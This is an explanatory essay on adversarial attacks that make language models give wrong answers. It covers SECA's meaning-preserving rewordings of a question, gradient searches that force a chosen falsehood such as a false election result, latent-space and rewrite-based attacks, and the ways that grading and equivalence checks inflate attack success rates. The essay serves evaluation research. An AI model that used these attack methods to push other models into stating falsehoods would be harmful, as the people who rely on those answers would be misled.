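# Adversarially Elicited Hallucinations: Real Weaknesses of Language Models or Artefacts of the Attack and the Grader

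## What an elicited hallucination is and why its meaning is disputed

Large language models sometimes state false things confidently, a failure that researchers call hallucination. Some researchers study it by searching for a wording of a question that makes a model go wrong, then reporting how often the search succeeds. For example, in *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for the value of p in 24 = 2p, a question from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The options were 4, 8, 12 and 24. The model chose 12 and explained that dividing both sides by 2 gives the answer. When they kept the same options but changed the question to "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the model chose 8. Its explanation began correctly by dividing 24 by 2, but then continued with "12/2=6/1=8" and concluded that doubling 8 gives 24.

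Anyone who can do the sum sees that the two wordings are the same question. A wrong answer to the reworded version may mean that the model's grasp of elementary algebra fails when the phrasing changes. Wrong answers alone don't establish this, however many there are, because a model can answer incorrectly after a rewording for several reasons, most of them unrelated to the rewording. How much of a published failure rate is due to each reason remains an open question.

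### The terms

A hallucination is a model output that presents a claim as established when it is false or not supported by the source the model was given. Hallucinations can be factuality errors, which contradict facts about the world (such as the claim that twice 8 is 24), or faithfulness errors, which contradict or go beyond the text or question the model was given. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

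*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the separate histories of the two kinds. The word first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any statement the original document did not support, even a true one. It came to mean a false claim about the world only later. The paper illustrates the resulting confusion with a model that is given a text that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

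They propose that evaluators fix three things beforehand: what counts as the true state of affairs, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is judged false. Claims can also be judged unknown. This definition doesn't count unknown claims as hallucinations, but the older summarization usage would, so two careful people can score the same answer differently without either making a mistake.

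An adversarial prompt is one that somebody chose, by hand or by automated search, because it makes a model fail. It can be a natural rewording of a question, a string of gibberish or an instruction to lie. The target model is the model under attack, as distinct from any other models that write or check the prompts. The grader is the fixed rule, person or language model that decides whether an answer counts as a hallucination. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions on which an attack produces an answer that the grader counts as a failure.

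### From a question to a percentage

An attack success rate depends on how questions are chosen, how prompts are found and checked, and how answers are sampled and graded. Liang and colleagues chose 347 MMLU questions in 16 subjects, keeping only those on which every target model gave the correct option its highest probability. For each question, one language model proposed rewordings, and they kept those that made a particular wrong option more likely. A second model, the equivalence checker, judged whether each rewording was semantically equivalent to the original, meaning that the two ask the same thing, each implies the other, and both have the same correct answer. They then sampled the target model's answers with randomness in its word choice turned on, and a third model graded them. An attack succeeded if the target picked a wrong option and the grader classed its explanation as a factuality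 or faithfulness error.

The reported best-of-K attack success rate (ASR@K) is the share of questions with at least one success in K tries. With thirty tries, it was 80 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and 37 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Other researchers also call their results hallucinations but elicit and count them differently. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) wrote the false answers in advance (for instance, that Donald Trump won the 2020 election) and counted a success when people judged that the model's reply matched. They calculated the success rate over all pairs of question and false answer. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) gave models a document to answer from and calculated the rate over only the questions that a model had answered faithfully before the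 attack. Their failures include abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or says the information is insufficient. Abstaining is an error when the document contains the answer, but it is a different error from inventing one. Under one of their attacks, 56 percent of the failures were labelled abstentions.

The number of tries matters as much as the denominator. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with harmful requests, and the same arithmetic applies to elicited hallucinations. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on one try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that succeeds 1 percent of the time therefore has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The paper uses 392 because a published study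 made that many tries and compared the result with a rival method's single try. With 30 tries, the chance is 26 percent for the same prompt and 79 percent for one that succeeds 5 percent of the time.

### Five ways to score a failure

Suppose, then, that a grader has marked the reworded algebra question as a failure. Any of the following may have happened.

1. The model never knew the answer. It got the original right by luck or by elimination, and would not get it right reliably in any wording.
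2. The model would have erred anyway. It usually gives 12 but slips now and then, whatever the phrasing, and one of the attacker's many tries caught a slip. This is a baseline error.
3. The question changed. If the rewording had turned 24 = 2p into 24 = 3p, then 8 would be the right answer, and a grader still working from the old key would mark it wrong.
4. The grader was wrong. The model answered 12, perhaps in a sentence where the scoring rule expected a letter, and lost the mark.
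5. The wording caused a real error. The model reliably gives 12 when people ask in other ways, the new wording asks the same thing, and this wording leads it to 8.

Only the last of the five is an attack-induced error, and readers tend to assume this explanation when they see a high attack success rate. Each of the other four enters at an identifiable step. Missing knowledge enters when the researchers choose questions, baseline errors when they sample answers, changed questions when they check that the meaning is unchanged, and false marks when they grade.

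The published algebra example meets most of these criteria. The two questions are equivalent, 8 is wrong, and the model's working was correct the first time. But with only one answer to each wording, the error could be an ordinary slip. The prompt ended with "The correct answer is option:", so the model had to name a letter before doing any working. It could have sampled the wrong letter by chance, and the strange arithmetic that followed may just be a justification of that letter.

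This possibility is worth taking seriously across the whole experiment. Liang and colleagues also ran the unaltered questions through the same thirty tries. Llama-3.2-3B produced a scored failure on 48 percent of them and Qwen-2.5-7B on 10 percent, even though the researchers had already removed every question on which a target model did not favour the correct option. The rewordings clearly raised the failure rate, but by less than 80 percentage points.

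### The dispute

Yao and colleagues make the broadest claim, that hallucinations are a kind of adversarial example (an input altered to make a model fail) and therefore "a basic property of LLMs". In 81 percent of cases, their prompts made of random tokens led Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, to state the falsehood the researchers had chosen. Their theoretical argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They prove that an attention block, a basic component of these models, can give any output if its numerical input can be changed freely, and the proof works by replacing every input token with the desired output token. Someone who rephrases a question can't change the input that freely.

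Liang and colleagues hold that only realistic rewordings are informative. They argue that users don't type gibberish, that a model told to "respond falsely" is following instructions, and that a changed equation should get a changed answer. In an account for the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, Liang gives the example of a student who restates a maths question to make it clearer. This view seems right about which failures are worth looking for. It also rules out prompts that change the question, provided the equivalence checker works. But even with a natural rewording, the model might have made the same error on the original question, or the grader may misjudge the answer.

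A third camp thinks scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve prompt templates each. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

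That effect is large enough to be a reason for wariness about older results that rest on rigid scoring. But it doesn't settle the question for adversarial prompts, because Hua and colleagues varied instructions and answer formats without searching for templates that would make a model fail. Even when human annotators judged the answers, correctness varied across the twelve templates for 27 percent of questions.

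Newer evidence suggests that wording has a real effect even when answers are scored better. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared how often a model's answers disagreed when it was asked a question repeatedly in the same words and when it was asked in different but equivalent words. They did not select the rewordings for causing failure. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated samples did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B disagreed with itself 6.6 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2 percent when it changed. Repetition alone therefore accounts for a good part of the inconsistency, and wording accounts for more. The comparison does not show how much further a deliberate search for wordings that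 cause failure could raise the figure, or how much of that increase would be real error.

### What hangs on the answer

People use these rates to compare models, but the comparison can depend on choices that have little to do with the models. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues measured how closely the rankings of four open models agreed from one template to another. The average rank correlation was about 0.30 with the rigid scoring and 0.92 with a language model as judge, so the ranking under rigid scoring depended largely on the template.

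Even a good grader can mislead if its mix of errors differs between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a grader that is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. If the grader catches 90 percent of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30 percent of its good answers, that system's measured failure rate is 60 percent. If it catches 76 percent of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16 percent of its good answers, the measured rate is 46 percent.

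Results also depend on whether a model must succeed on just one wording of a question or on all of them. Faghih and colleagues looked at 118 pairs of models whose average success across rewordings was nearly equal. In about half the pairs, one model scored higher when a single success in five wordings was enough, and the other scored higher when all five had to succeed. A best-of-K attack success rate applies the stricter test, since it counts a question against the model if any try fails. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write paraphrases that provoke errors, similarly finds that stronger models generally err less on any single paraphrase but still fail in the worst case.

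A real drop in accuracy does not always mean more hallucination. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on multiple-choice factual questions, using nine wordings, two of which pressed a false answer on the model. Under the most damaging wording, a model lost between 9 and 79 percent of the answers it had first got right. Many of those answers, however, changed to "I don't know" or to some other option. Llama-3-8B lost 72 percent of its correct answers when the prompt cited a supposed expert, but adopted the expert's false answer less than 1 percent of the time. How to read that result depends on whether the worry is that models repeat a user's mistakes or that they stop answering.

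The choice of remedy depends even more directly on the cause. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates wrong answers from a model that lacks the right answer from those given by a model that demonstrably has it. Adding a line to the prompt that asked for factual and precise answers corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and setting, but never much more than 3 percent of those made in ignorance. A model that lacks the fact needs to use an outside source or abstain. If a model errs at random, taking a vote among several of its answers may help more than any work on phrasing. Training on paraphrases makes sense when the wording caused the error.

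If the question changed or the grader erred, the model doesn't need fixing, and trying to fix it could do harm. For example, if a developer retrained a model on its scored failures, and these included 24 = 3p with the old answer key, the developer would be teaching the model that p is 12 when it is 8.

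## How attacks search for prompts that cause errors

An automated attack on a language model tries many prompts, scores each one and keeps the best. Attacks differ in which prompts they allow and in what the score measures, and both choices limit what a success can show. If an attacker may type anything, a success shows only that some input produces a falsehood. To show that ordinary rewording makes a model fail on questions it can otherwise answer, an attacker needs tighter rules about the prompt and a score that reflects what the model would answer.

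### Forcing a chosen sentence

In 2023, Yao and colleagues ran a search with very few restrictions. They collected common-sense questions with correct answers, then turned each answer into a falsehood by swapping its subject, verb or object at random. For each falsehood, they looked for a prompt that would make the model state it.

Their search works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Inside the model, a list of numbers stands for each token, so researchers with access to those numbers can calculate how a small change in them would affect the probability of the falsehood. For each possible swap, they estimated the gain in log probability as

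(e_new − e_old) · ∇ log p(falsehood | prompt)

Here e_old and e_new are the vectors that represent the old and new tokens, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the falsehood more likely. They listed the most promising swaps at every position, tested a random sample of them, kept the best one and repeated the process.

One version of the attack started from a real question and replaced only a few tokens. When a question about the Second World War was changed this way, Vicuna-7B said the war started in September 2022 because the United States had declared war on an Islamic caliphate. The other version started from random tokens and ended up with a string that is meaningless to a human reader. With Vicuna-7B, the first version succeeded on 92 percent of the falsehoods and the second on 81 percent. With LLaMA2-7B-chat, the rates were 54 and 31 percent. Each percentage matches a whole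 number out of 26 after rounding, which suggests a test set of about 26 falsehoods.

Yao and colleagues compare these results with adversarial examples in image recognition, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier mislabel a photograph. They see the same structure in hallucinations, since the question reads the same to a person but the model's answer no longer fits it. They use the random strings to extend the argument, because the strings resemble nothing in the training data and so a partly memorized passage can't explain the false reply. They also adjusted the input numbers directly, without requiring them to correspond to real tokens, and could make Vicuna-7B produce 99.86 percent of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

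The comparison with photographs works only if the altered question still means the same thing. Yao and colleagues had no automatic measure of meaning that they trusted, so they limited the number of swaps instead. But a single swap can turn 24 = 2p into 24 = 3p, which has a different solution. The comparison also fails for random strings, because they contain no question for the model to get wrong.

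The search works the same way whether the target sentence is true or false. An attacker could use it to look for a meaningless string that makes the model say Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and nobody would take that string as evidence that the model knew the result. Forcing a falsehood shows that someone with access to a model's internals can steer its output. That matters for security, but it is very weak evidence about what the model knows.

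### Which prompts to rule out

Liang and colleagues designed SECA (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks) in response to work of this kind. They require a reworded question to keep the meaning of the original and to read like something a person would write. They sort earlier attacks by which of these requirements their prompts break.

Gibberish attacks make the prompt incoherent, as in "What is t)(?e va%&* of p in 24 = 2p? with@Now"!". The paper puts Yao and colleagues' method in this group, along with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a jailbreak method that chooses token swaps in much the same way. In its tests, using GCG to elicit wrong answers worked less well than leaving the questions unaltered. On Llama-3.2-3B, GCG produced a scored failure for 6 percent of questions in thirty tries, against 48 percent for the unaltered questions. GCG starts by adding a nonsense ending to the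 question, and in these tests that lowered the probability of the wrong answer so much that the rest of the search never raised it back to its original level.

In a trivial attack, the user tells the model to answer falsely, as in "Respond falsely: What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" A model that complies has only done what the user asked. In a jailbreak, by contrast, compliance is the failure because the developer wants the model to refuse.

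Meaning-shift attacks replace the original question with a different one that reads naturally, such as asking for the value of p in 24 = 3p. Liang and colleagues include several methods that use a language model to write the attack in this category, because the resulting prompts often drift from the original task.

These objections seem right, although they apply to prompts more than to methods. A gradient search can produce a sensible sentence, and a language model asked for a faithful paraphrase can change the question. The coherence rule also excludes some realistic inputs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people can understand prompts with a few typos or stray characters, yet they treat such prompts as incoherent. Users often make typos, so a model that fails on them has a practical weakness that SECA won't find.

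### One round of SECA

SECA's search is easiest to follow from its objective:

maximise log P(y\* | x), subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X

Here x₀ is the original question, x is a rewording and y\* is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. In the experiments, y\* is a single token, the letter of the wrong option to which the target model assigns the highest probability. SE equals 1 when the equivalence checker approves the rewording. X is the set of rewordings written by the proposer, which is a language model. SECA doesn't test coherence during the search because Liang and colleagues assume that the proposer's rewordings are coherent.

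The search keeps a short list of N prompts, which all start as copies of the original question. In each round, the proposer writes M rewordings of every prompt on the list. Its instructions vary at random in verb, style and template, because otherwise it tends to repeat itself. The attacker then reads the probability that the target model gives to y\* after each rewording. If that probability is higher than the best so far, the rewording goes to the checker. The checker compares it with the original question rather than the prompt it came from, so small changes in meaning can't build up unnoticed over many rounds. Approved rewordings join the list, and the search keeps the N prompts with the highest probabilities.

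The following round uses the algebra question, with N = 2, M = 3 and invented scores. The options are A (4), B (8), C (12) and D (24), and the attacker wants the model to choose B. The list contains the original question, which gives B a probability of 0.02, and "Find p, given that 24 equals 2p", which gives B a probability of 0.05.

| Rewording | Probability of B | Log probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
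| Solve 24 = 2p for p. | 0.01 | −4.61 | Dropped, below 0.05 |
| Given that 24 equals twice p, what number is p? | 0.09 | −2.41 | Approved |
| Find p, given that 24 equals 3p. | 0.80 | −0.22 | Rejected by the checker |
| What value must p take for 2p to equal 24? | 0.03 | −3.51 | Dropped, below 0.05 |
| Which number p gives 24 when doubled? | 0.04 | −3.22 | Dropped, below 0.05 |
| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 0.20 | −1.61 | Approved |

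The two approved rewordings have the highest scores among the permitted prompts, so they replace both prompts on the list and the next round starts from them. The search stops when the log probability passes a set threshold or the rounds run out. For most of the target models, the scores levelled off within 30 rounds.

The rejected prompt has by far the highest score because 8 is the right answer to it. If the checker had missed the change, the search would have selected that prompt in this round. This is a general hazard of the method, since the rewordings that the checker most needs to reject often have the highest scores. Human annotators did reject some rewordings that SECA's checker had approved. Liang and colleagues used a cheap model as the proposer and a stronger one as the checker, which makes sense given how much depends on the checker.

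The winning prompt isn't very misleading either, since it raises the probability of B from 0.02, for the original question, to only 0.20. Over thirty tries, though, this raises the chance of getting B at least once from 45 percent to 99.9 percent. An attack can therefore greatly raise a best-of-30 rate without finding any wording on which the model usually errs.

Because the score uses a log scale, raising the wrong option's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as much as raising it from 0.01 to 1, although the first change hardly affects the model's answers and the second makes it certain to choose the wrong option. Liang and colleagues found that the score tended to rise most on models that initially gave the wrong option little probability, and most of all on GPT-4o-Mini. A large gain in the score is therefore a poor measure of how badly a model has been misled. The final score is still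 informative, because models with higher final scores also had higher attack success rates.

SECA's prompts were usually longer than the originals and had a wider vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra words obscure the question's meaning. The attack also worked less well in a few subjects that rely mainly on recall, such as law and philosophy, than in subjects that require reasoning. This might mean that rewording disrupts a model's reasoning more than its recall of facts, but the subjects differ in other ways too. The philosophy questions, for instance, had a varied vocabulary even before rewording.

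### Mixing rewordings inside the model

SECA can choose only among the sentences its proposer writes. *REALISTA* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) widens the choice by searching in latent space, where a model represents text as lists of numbers. Its code is in the repository of SECA's first author, Buyun Liang.

Earlier latent-space attacks could move freely in any direction, but the points they reached often turned back into text that no longer asked the same question. *REALISTA* restricts the directions. For each question, it builds a dictionary of edits, each of which corresponds to an equivalent and coherent rewording, and then searches over combinations of them. If z₀ represents the original question and d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions of the valid edits, the idea can be written as

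z = z₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where the search adjusts the weights w. Suppose that one edit turns "24 = 2p" into words and another makes the question conditional. SECA would have to wait for its proposer to write a sentence that does both. With weights, the attacker can apply a lot of the first edit and a little of the second, and adjust the amounts smoothly.

The restriction makes a change of meaning less likely but can't rule it out. Two edits may each preserve a question's meaning but change it when combined. The final question therefore needs its own equivalence check, even if the attacker chose each edit carefully.

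On open models, *REALISTA* matched or beat earlier realistic attacks. More importantly, it succeeded against large reasoning models (which write out their working before they answer) when they could answer in their own words. Earlier realistic attacks failed in that setting, and Liang and colleagues had listed both reasoning models and free-form answers as future work for SECA.

This result bears on the suspicion that SECA succeeds because the model must choose a letter before doing any work. A reasoning model that answers freely can work through the problem first, so its errors are harder to attribute to the format. It is less clear why the earlier attacks failed. Reasoning models may be less susceptible to rewording, but SECA may also have failed because its search follows the probability of one answer token at the start of a reply, and a model that reasons first doesn't put its answer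 there. Free-form answers are also harder to grade, since a rule can check a letter but a person or a model has to interpret a paragraph.

### Rewriting without a chosen wrong answer

Other researchers don't choose the false answer in advance. In *The Illusionist's Prompt*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that Yao and colleagues' attack needs a preset false answer and access to the model's internals, and that its nonsense prompts are easy to filter out. When they tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, it stopped every prompt from Yao and colleagues' attack but none from the new one.

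Their method involves hardly any search. They give GPT-4o six fixed guidelines and ask it to rewrite each question to be harder to read, less formal and less concrete. The guidelines call for extra clauses, rearranged phrases, rhetorical questions and rare grammar. They also suggest metaphors, emojis and spellings that replace letters with digits. The rewriting model gets no feedback from the target, so the same prompt can be used on any model.

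Wang and colleagues used the questions in TruthfulQA, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 (no factual errors) to 10. The average rose from 3.9 to 6.1 for LLaMA-2 and from 2.5 to 4.1 for Gemini 2.0. They also had people judge GPT-4o's answers to questions rewritten in only one of the three ways. Accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent when the questions were harder to read, to 83 percent when they were less formal and to 67 percent when they were less concrete. These percentages all match whole numbers of answers out of 12, so the largest fall could represent as few as three answers.

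Nobody selected the rewrites that fooled the target, so these averages avoid a bias that affects SECA. Their weakness is that rewriting may change the question. Wang and colleagues used a similarity score to measure how well the rewrites preserved meaning. An unchanged question scores 1 and a random one 0.07, and their rewrites averaged 0.66. A sentence full of metaphors and emojis may be related to the original question without asking exactly the same thing. Repeated rewriting produced more factual errors but also lowered the similarity, as would be expected if some of the errors came from a changed question.

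Another of their experiments provides similar but inconclusive evidence. They gave GPT-4o the question and relevant text from Google Search, and its average error score still rose from 2.9 to 4.8 under attack. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation when the model has search results. Either the rewrite made the question hard to understand, or it led the search engine and the model to a different question.

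*Dive into Ambiguity* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts with a method modelled on A\*, a classic algorithm for finding short routes. A\* first explores the option with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance remaining. In the paper's version, each point is a prompt and each step is a rewrite. The method has no reliable way to estimate how many rewrites remain before a model errs, so it replaces g and h with rough measures. It uses the amount of editing, the distance from the average meaning of a group of paraphrases, and the distance between the model's answer and a plausible wrong answer. The method has none of A\*'s guarantees, and it needs only the target model's text output.

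The attack rewrites questions at three levels of aggressiveness. At the lowest level, a single model makes small changes. At the next, two models propose ambiguous versions and a third merges them. At the highest, several models debate their ways of obscuring the question and combine them. The search shifts towards the more aggressive levels as repeated rewriting makes the candidates more alike. A verifier compares each answer with the reference answer, and the attack succeeds if the verifier marks any answer wrong within the permitted number of attempts.

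Wang, Huang and colleagues included a baseline in which a random reference point replaced the useful guidance. On 128 common-sense questions with twenty attempts each, this baseline succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 18 percent of questions, compared with 27 percent when the distance to the wrong answer guided the search. Against LLaMA2-13B, the baseline did slightly better than the guided search, with 46 percent compared with 44.5 percent, so the paper's statement that every form of guidance consistently beats the baseline is not quite right. Making the rewrites more aggressive over time had a much larger effect, raising the rates to 40 percent for GPT-4.1 and 76 percent for LLaMA2-13B under the best schedule for each.

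So the attack's success depends more on how much the rewriters may change than on how well the search is guided. That success would be good evidence of fragile knowledge if the meaning stayed fixed, and Wang, Huang and colleagues do include a step that checks and repairs the meaning. But the search guided only by the wrong answer also lost similarity fastest, and it needed extra model calls to preserve the meaning at more than twice the random baseline's rate. When language models labelled the changes in the successful rewrites, one label was presupposition, in which a question takes some claim for granted. A rewrite that adds an assumption changes the question, even if it keeps the topic and most of the words.

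### Token probabilities and graders' verdicts

SECA searches for prompts that raise the probability of a token, while other attacks keep whichever prompt a grader scores worst. This choice of objective affects which false successes a search is likely to find.

A token's probability may not reflect what the model would say if it could answer freely. Rewording a question might make the letter B more likely because of how the sentence leads into the list of options, without affecting the model's algebra. Liang and colleagues gave target models the adversarial question together with the wrong letter and asked for an explanation. Most of the errors their grader found were factual, but a model that has to explain why 8 is the answer to 24 = 2p can hardly avoid saying something false. The experiment shows that wrong letters lead to false explanations, but it doesn't show why the model chose the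 wrong letter.

The target phrase can also represent the wrong kind of failure. Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of SECA adapted to answers drawn from documents. One maximised the probability of "Unable to answer", and abstentions made up 56 percent of its failures. The other maximised a judge's score for hallucination, and abstentions made up 23 percent. Most of this gap seems to come from the models, since the first version ran on small open models and the second on commercial ones. When they ran PAIR, an attack in which one language model revises a prompt in response to a judge's scores, on both groups, its share of abstentions fell similarly, from 44 percent on the open models to 23 percent on the commercial ones. Even so, a search for prompts that make a model say "Unable to answer" does not target invented facts, so the resulting rate is a poor guide to how often a model makes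 things up.

A search guided by a grader avoids these problems, because the grader reads whole answers and can recognise falsehoods that nobody thought of in advance. But the search also collects the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5 percent of correct answers, and an attacker tries twenty rewordings of a question that the model answers correctly every time. If the grader's mistakes are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that it flags at least one answer. The attacker would keep that prompt and report a success, although the model never made an error. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. If a grader tends to mark long or hedged answers as false, the search can come to favour prompts that produce such answers.

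SECA has some protection here because its grader is not used in the search, and because a success also requires the model to choose a wrong option, which a fixed rule can check. In a grader-guided attack, the obvious precaution is to use one grader to guide the search and another to score the final answers. The second grader would catch most of the first one's chance mistakes but miss those that both tend to make, and two language models trained on similar data may well share many of these.

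## Whether the rewritten question still asks the same thing

A wrong answer to a reworded question is informative only if the correct answer has not changed. Researchers therefore need a test that distinguishes a rewording from a new question and remains reliable during an automated search for failures.

### Similar wording

Many attacks rely on a measure of similarity. A separate model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the attacker calculates the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v:

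cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The attacker keeps only rewordings that score above some threshold.

Similarity measures how much two sentences have in common, which is a poor guide to whether they have the same answer. The questions about 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p differ by only one character but have different answers. The version about doubling p looks much less like the original, 24 = 2p, but is equivalent to it. Liang and colleagues therefore required equivalence rather than similarity.

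Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues ran the token-swapping attack GCG with thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99, then had a language model judge whether each successful prompt was equivalent to the original. Even at 0.99, the judge rejected three quarters of the apparent successes on Gemma-3-1B and four fifths of those on Llama-3.2-1B. The paper gives lower rejection rates, 60 and 67 percent, because it divides by all the questions attacked rather than by the successes. The test was small, and these figures could come from as few as 12 apparent successes on Gemma and 10 on Llama, of which the judge accepted 3 and 2.

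### Entailment in both directions

The usual alternative is mutual entailment, where each question entails the other. Since questions aren't true or false, a reasonable reading is that one question entails another if a full answer to the first also answers the second. "What is p?" entails "Is p even?", but not the other way round, so the two are not equivalent.

Mutual entailment is not enough to show that two questions ask the same thing, especially in mathematics. Liang and colleagues give the example of a question about the value of p in 24 = 2p, reworded to ask for the value of 2p. Anyone who knows one value can work out the other, so the questions entail each other, but their answers are 12 and 24. SECA's equivalence checker therefore requires a rewording to meet five criteria. For each criterion, the table gives an invented rewording of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" that breaks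 it, though most of these rewordings break more than one.

| Criterion | Rewording that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Each question entails the other | If 24 = 2p, is p even? |
| The rewording adds no information beyond the original question and its answer options | If two tickets cost 24 dollars at a price of p each, what is p? |
| It leaves out nothing essential | What is the value of p in 2p? |
| It keeps the original meaning | What is the value of 2p in 24 = 2p? |
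| It has the same correct answer | What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? |

The list is so strict that the ticket question fails for adding a story, even though it has the right answer and most teachers would accept it as the same exercise.

To make the check easier, Liang and colleagues give the checker the answer options and the correct answer to the original question. The checker must still test whether that answer fits the new question, and a model may treat it as correct without doing so.

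Sharma and colleagues also require entailment in both directions, but they allow a rewording to add information if it is important to the question and doesn't contradict it. They give their judge only the two questions, without the correct answer or the document that the target model must use. Because of these differences, a prompt could count as equivalent in one paper but not in the other.

### How often people disagree with the checker

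Liang and colleagues compared their checker with two human annotators, both volunteers who had studied science or engineering and knew the experiment well. The checker's recall was 1.00 against both, so it passed every rewording that either of them accepted. Its precision was 0.774 against one annotator and 0.677 against the other, so they rejected about 23% and 32%, respectively, of the rewordings it passed.

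If recall is low, the attacker loses some valid prompts and the attack looks weaker than it is, while low precision lets through rewrites that ask something different and makes the attack look stronger than it is.

The paper does not state how many pairs of questions the annotators judged or how the researchers chose them. The smallest sample that fits all the published figures is 52 pairs. The checker would have approved 31 of these, of which one annotator would have accepted 24 and the other 21. With a sample that small, the 95 percent confidence intervals for precision run from about 60 to 89 percent for the first annotator and from about 50 to 81 percent for the second. The sample must also have included pairs other than finished attack prompts, because the checker rejected some of the sampled pairs but had approved every finished prompt. Precision among the finished prompts, which determine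 the attack success rate, could be quite different.

SECA's other evidence on this point is circular. Liang and colleagues define a semantic equivalence error, which is 0 if the checker approves a prompt and 1 if it doesn't, and report an average of 0.00 for SECA. But the search had already discarded every prompt that the same checker rejected, so even a checker that approved everything would produce an average of 0.00, as would any other checker that gave the same verdict twice. The measure is more informative for GCG, which scored between 0.96 and 0.98, because GCG's search didn't use the checker.

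Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 150 examples across models, attacks and datasets. Their judge's precision was 0.815 against one annotator and 0.893 against the other, so people rejected 19 and 11 percent of what it passed. Its recall was 0.880 and 0.806. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

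Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.680 between the judge and one annotator and 0.639 between the judge and the other. The two annotators' agreement with each other was 0.634, so the judge matched each person about as well as they matched one another. (SECA's checker had similar values, 0.735 and 0.629.)

That is a decent result for the judge, but it also means that people often disagree about whether two questions are equivalent. A single precision figure does not show this disagreement, because it depends on whose judgement counts as correct.

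### How a search collects the checker's mistakes

A checker can be accurate on typical rewordings and still be unreliable on the ones an attack keeps. Suppose a language model writes 100 rewordings of a question, and 80 are equivalent to the original. The checker approves all 80 and, by mistake, 5 of the other 20. Its precision is 80 out of 85, or 94 percent.

Suppose an equivalent rewording produces a scored failure 5 percent of the time, and a rewording that changes the question does so 80 percent of the time because the grader still uses the answer to the original question. The expected numbers are as follows.

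| Stage | Equivalent | Changed | Share equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Approved by the checker | 80 | 5 | 94% |
| Scored as failures | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Only 6 percent of the approved prompts ask a different question, yet they account for half of the successes. In general, if π is the checker's precision on approved prompts, and a and b are the failure rates for equivalent and changed questions, the share of successes that are equivalent is

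πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

If a and b are equal, this equals π and selection does no harm. The value falls as changed questions cause failures more often.

A search that keeps only the best prompt can do worse. SECA's settings allow up to 270 rewordings per question. If 30 changed questions reach the checker during a search, and it independently has a 3 percent chance of missing each one, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one gets through. A missed change also shuts out valid prompts, because each new rewording has to beat the best score so far. Once a version of 24 = 3p is on the list with a probability of 0.8 for the wrong option, the search discards any valid rewording that reaches only 0.2.

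This argument applies only to changes that make the scored wrong answer more likely. Many of the prompts that SECA's annotators rejected may have added or lost a detail without affecting the answer, as the ticket question does. These changes lower the checker's measured precision but give the attack no special advantage. Liang and colleagues' figures don't separate the two kinds of change, so it is hard to say how much of SECA's success comes from changed questions.

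Older work on text classifiers provides some direct evidence of the effect. *Double Perturbation* (2021) searched for sentences in which replacing a word with a synonym would change a model's classification of the text as positive or negative. People then judged the sentiment before and after the replacement. Their judgement stayed the same for 85 percent of the original sentences and 71 percent of the sentences found by the search. This gap is in the direction that selection would predict, but its size is uncertain because the study checked only 100 attacks.

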